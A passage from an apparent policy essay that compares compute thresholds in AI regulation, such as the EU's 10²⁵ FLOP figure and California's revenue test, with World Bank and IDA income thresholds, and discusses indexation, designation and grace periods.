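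AI law needs indexation more than any other fix, and is furthest from having it. Indexing is hard even for income thresholds. Fantom and Serajuddin compared twelve possible price indices. Between 2000 and 2011, the World Bank's index rose by 36 percent, while a comparable index for the whole world rose by 60 percent. In some years a strong dollar pushed the income thresholds down, although prices were rising in nearly all the countries in the index.

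Heim and Koessler imagine that "effective compute", which adjusts for algorithmic efficiency, could one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI, with a standard set of benchmarks in place of a basket of goods. They advise regulators not to use it yet, because researchers haven't agreed on which benchmarks to include or when to test a model.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a simpler rule, under which regulators would adjust the threshold whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. If the first model to reach that score took 10²⁶ FLOP and a later one took 4 × 10²⁵, the threshold might fall to 4 × 10²⁵. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a threshold that would halt training altogether, but the same rule could work for reporting duties. The rule would depend on developers revealing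 how much compute their most efficient models took, and a developer that did so would bring more of its own models under the law by lowering the threshold.

In California's review, the department must recommend a definition that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If most of the models advancing the frontier are trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, that requirement favors a lower threshold, even though the largest training runs keep growing. The department must also follow any federal definition that fits the purposes of the state law, so Congress could set California's threshold.

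IDA has used exceptions to respond to events that an income figure doesn't reflect. For example, it gave Jordan and Lebanon temporary access when they took in large numbers of Syrian refugees. The European Commission could similarly make an exception for an AI model below 10²⁵ FLOP by designating it. But Jordan and Lebanon wanted IDA's help, whereas no provider is likely to ask for designation, so the Commission has to find such models itself. American state officials can't designate a model even if they find one.

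A second criterion can widen or narrow a rule's coverage. IDA's creditworthiness test and the EU's extra criteria both widen it in practice. The revenue test in the American state laws only narrows the group of developers with heavier duties, so it can't cover a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold.

A grace period is the repair least suited to compute thresholds. It helps with incomes because they fluctuate. The Bank's income classes have no grace period, and between fiscal 2002 and 2016 twelve countries moved to a different class and back within a few years. Mauritania, for example, rose to lower-middle income in fiscal 2012, fell back the next year and rose again the year after. A model's training compute can only go up, so a model that crosses a threshold can't fall back below it, and waiting two years would leave a dangerous model unexamined for much of its useful life.

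Revenue does fluctuate, however. A developer with revenue of $510 million one year and $490 million the next would take on California's heavier duties and then lose them, even if its models and safety staff stayed the same. A rule like IDA's, under which a company's status changed only after two years on the other side of the threshold, would prevent that. The state would probably want the delay to apply only when revenue falls below the threshold, so that a fast-growing company would take on the duties without delay.
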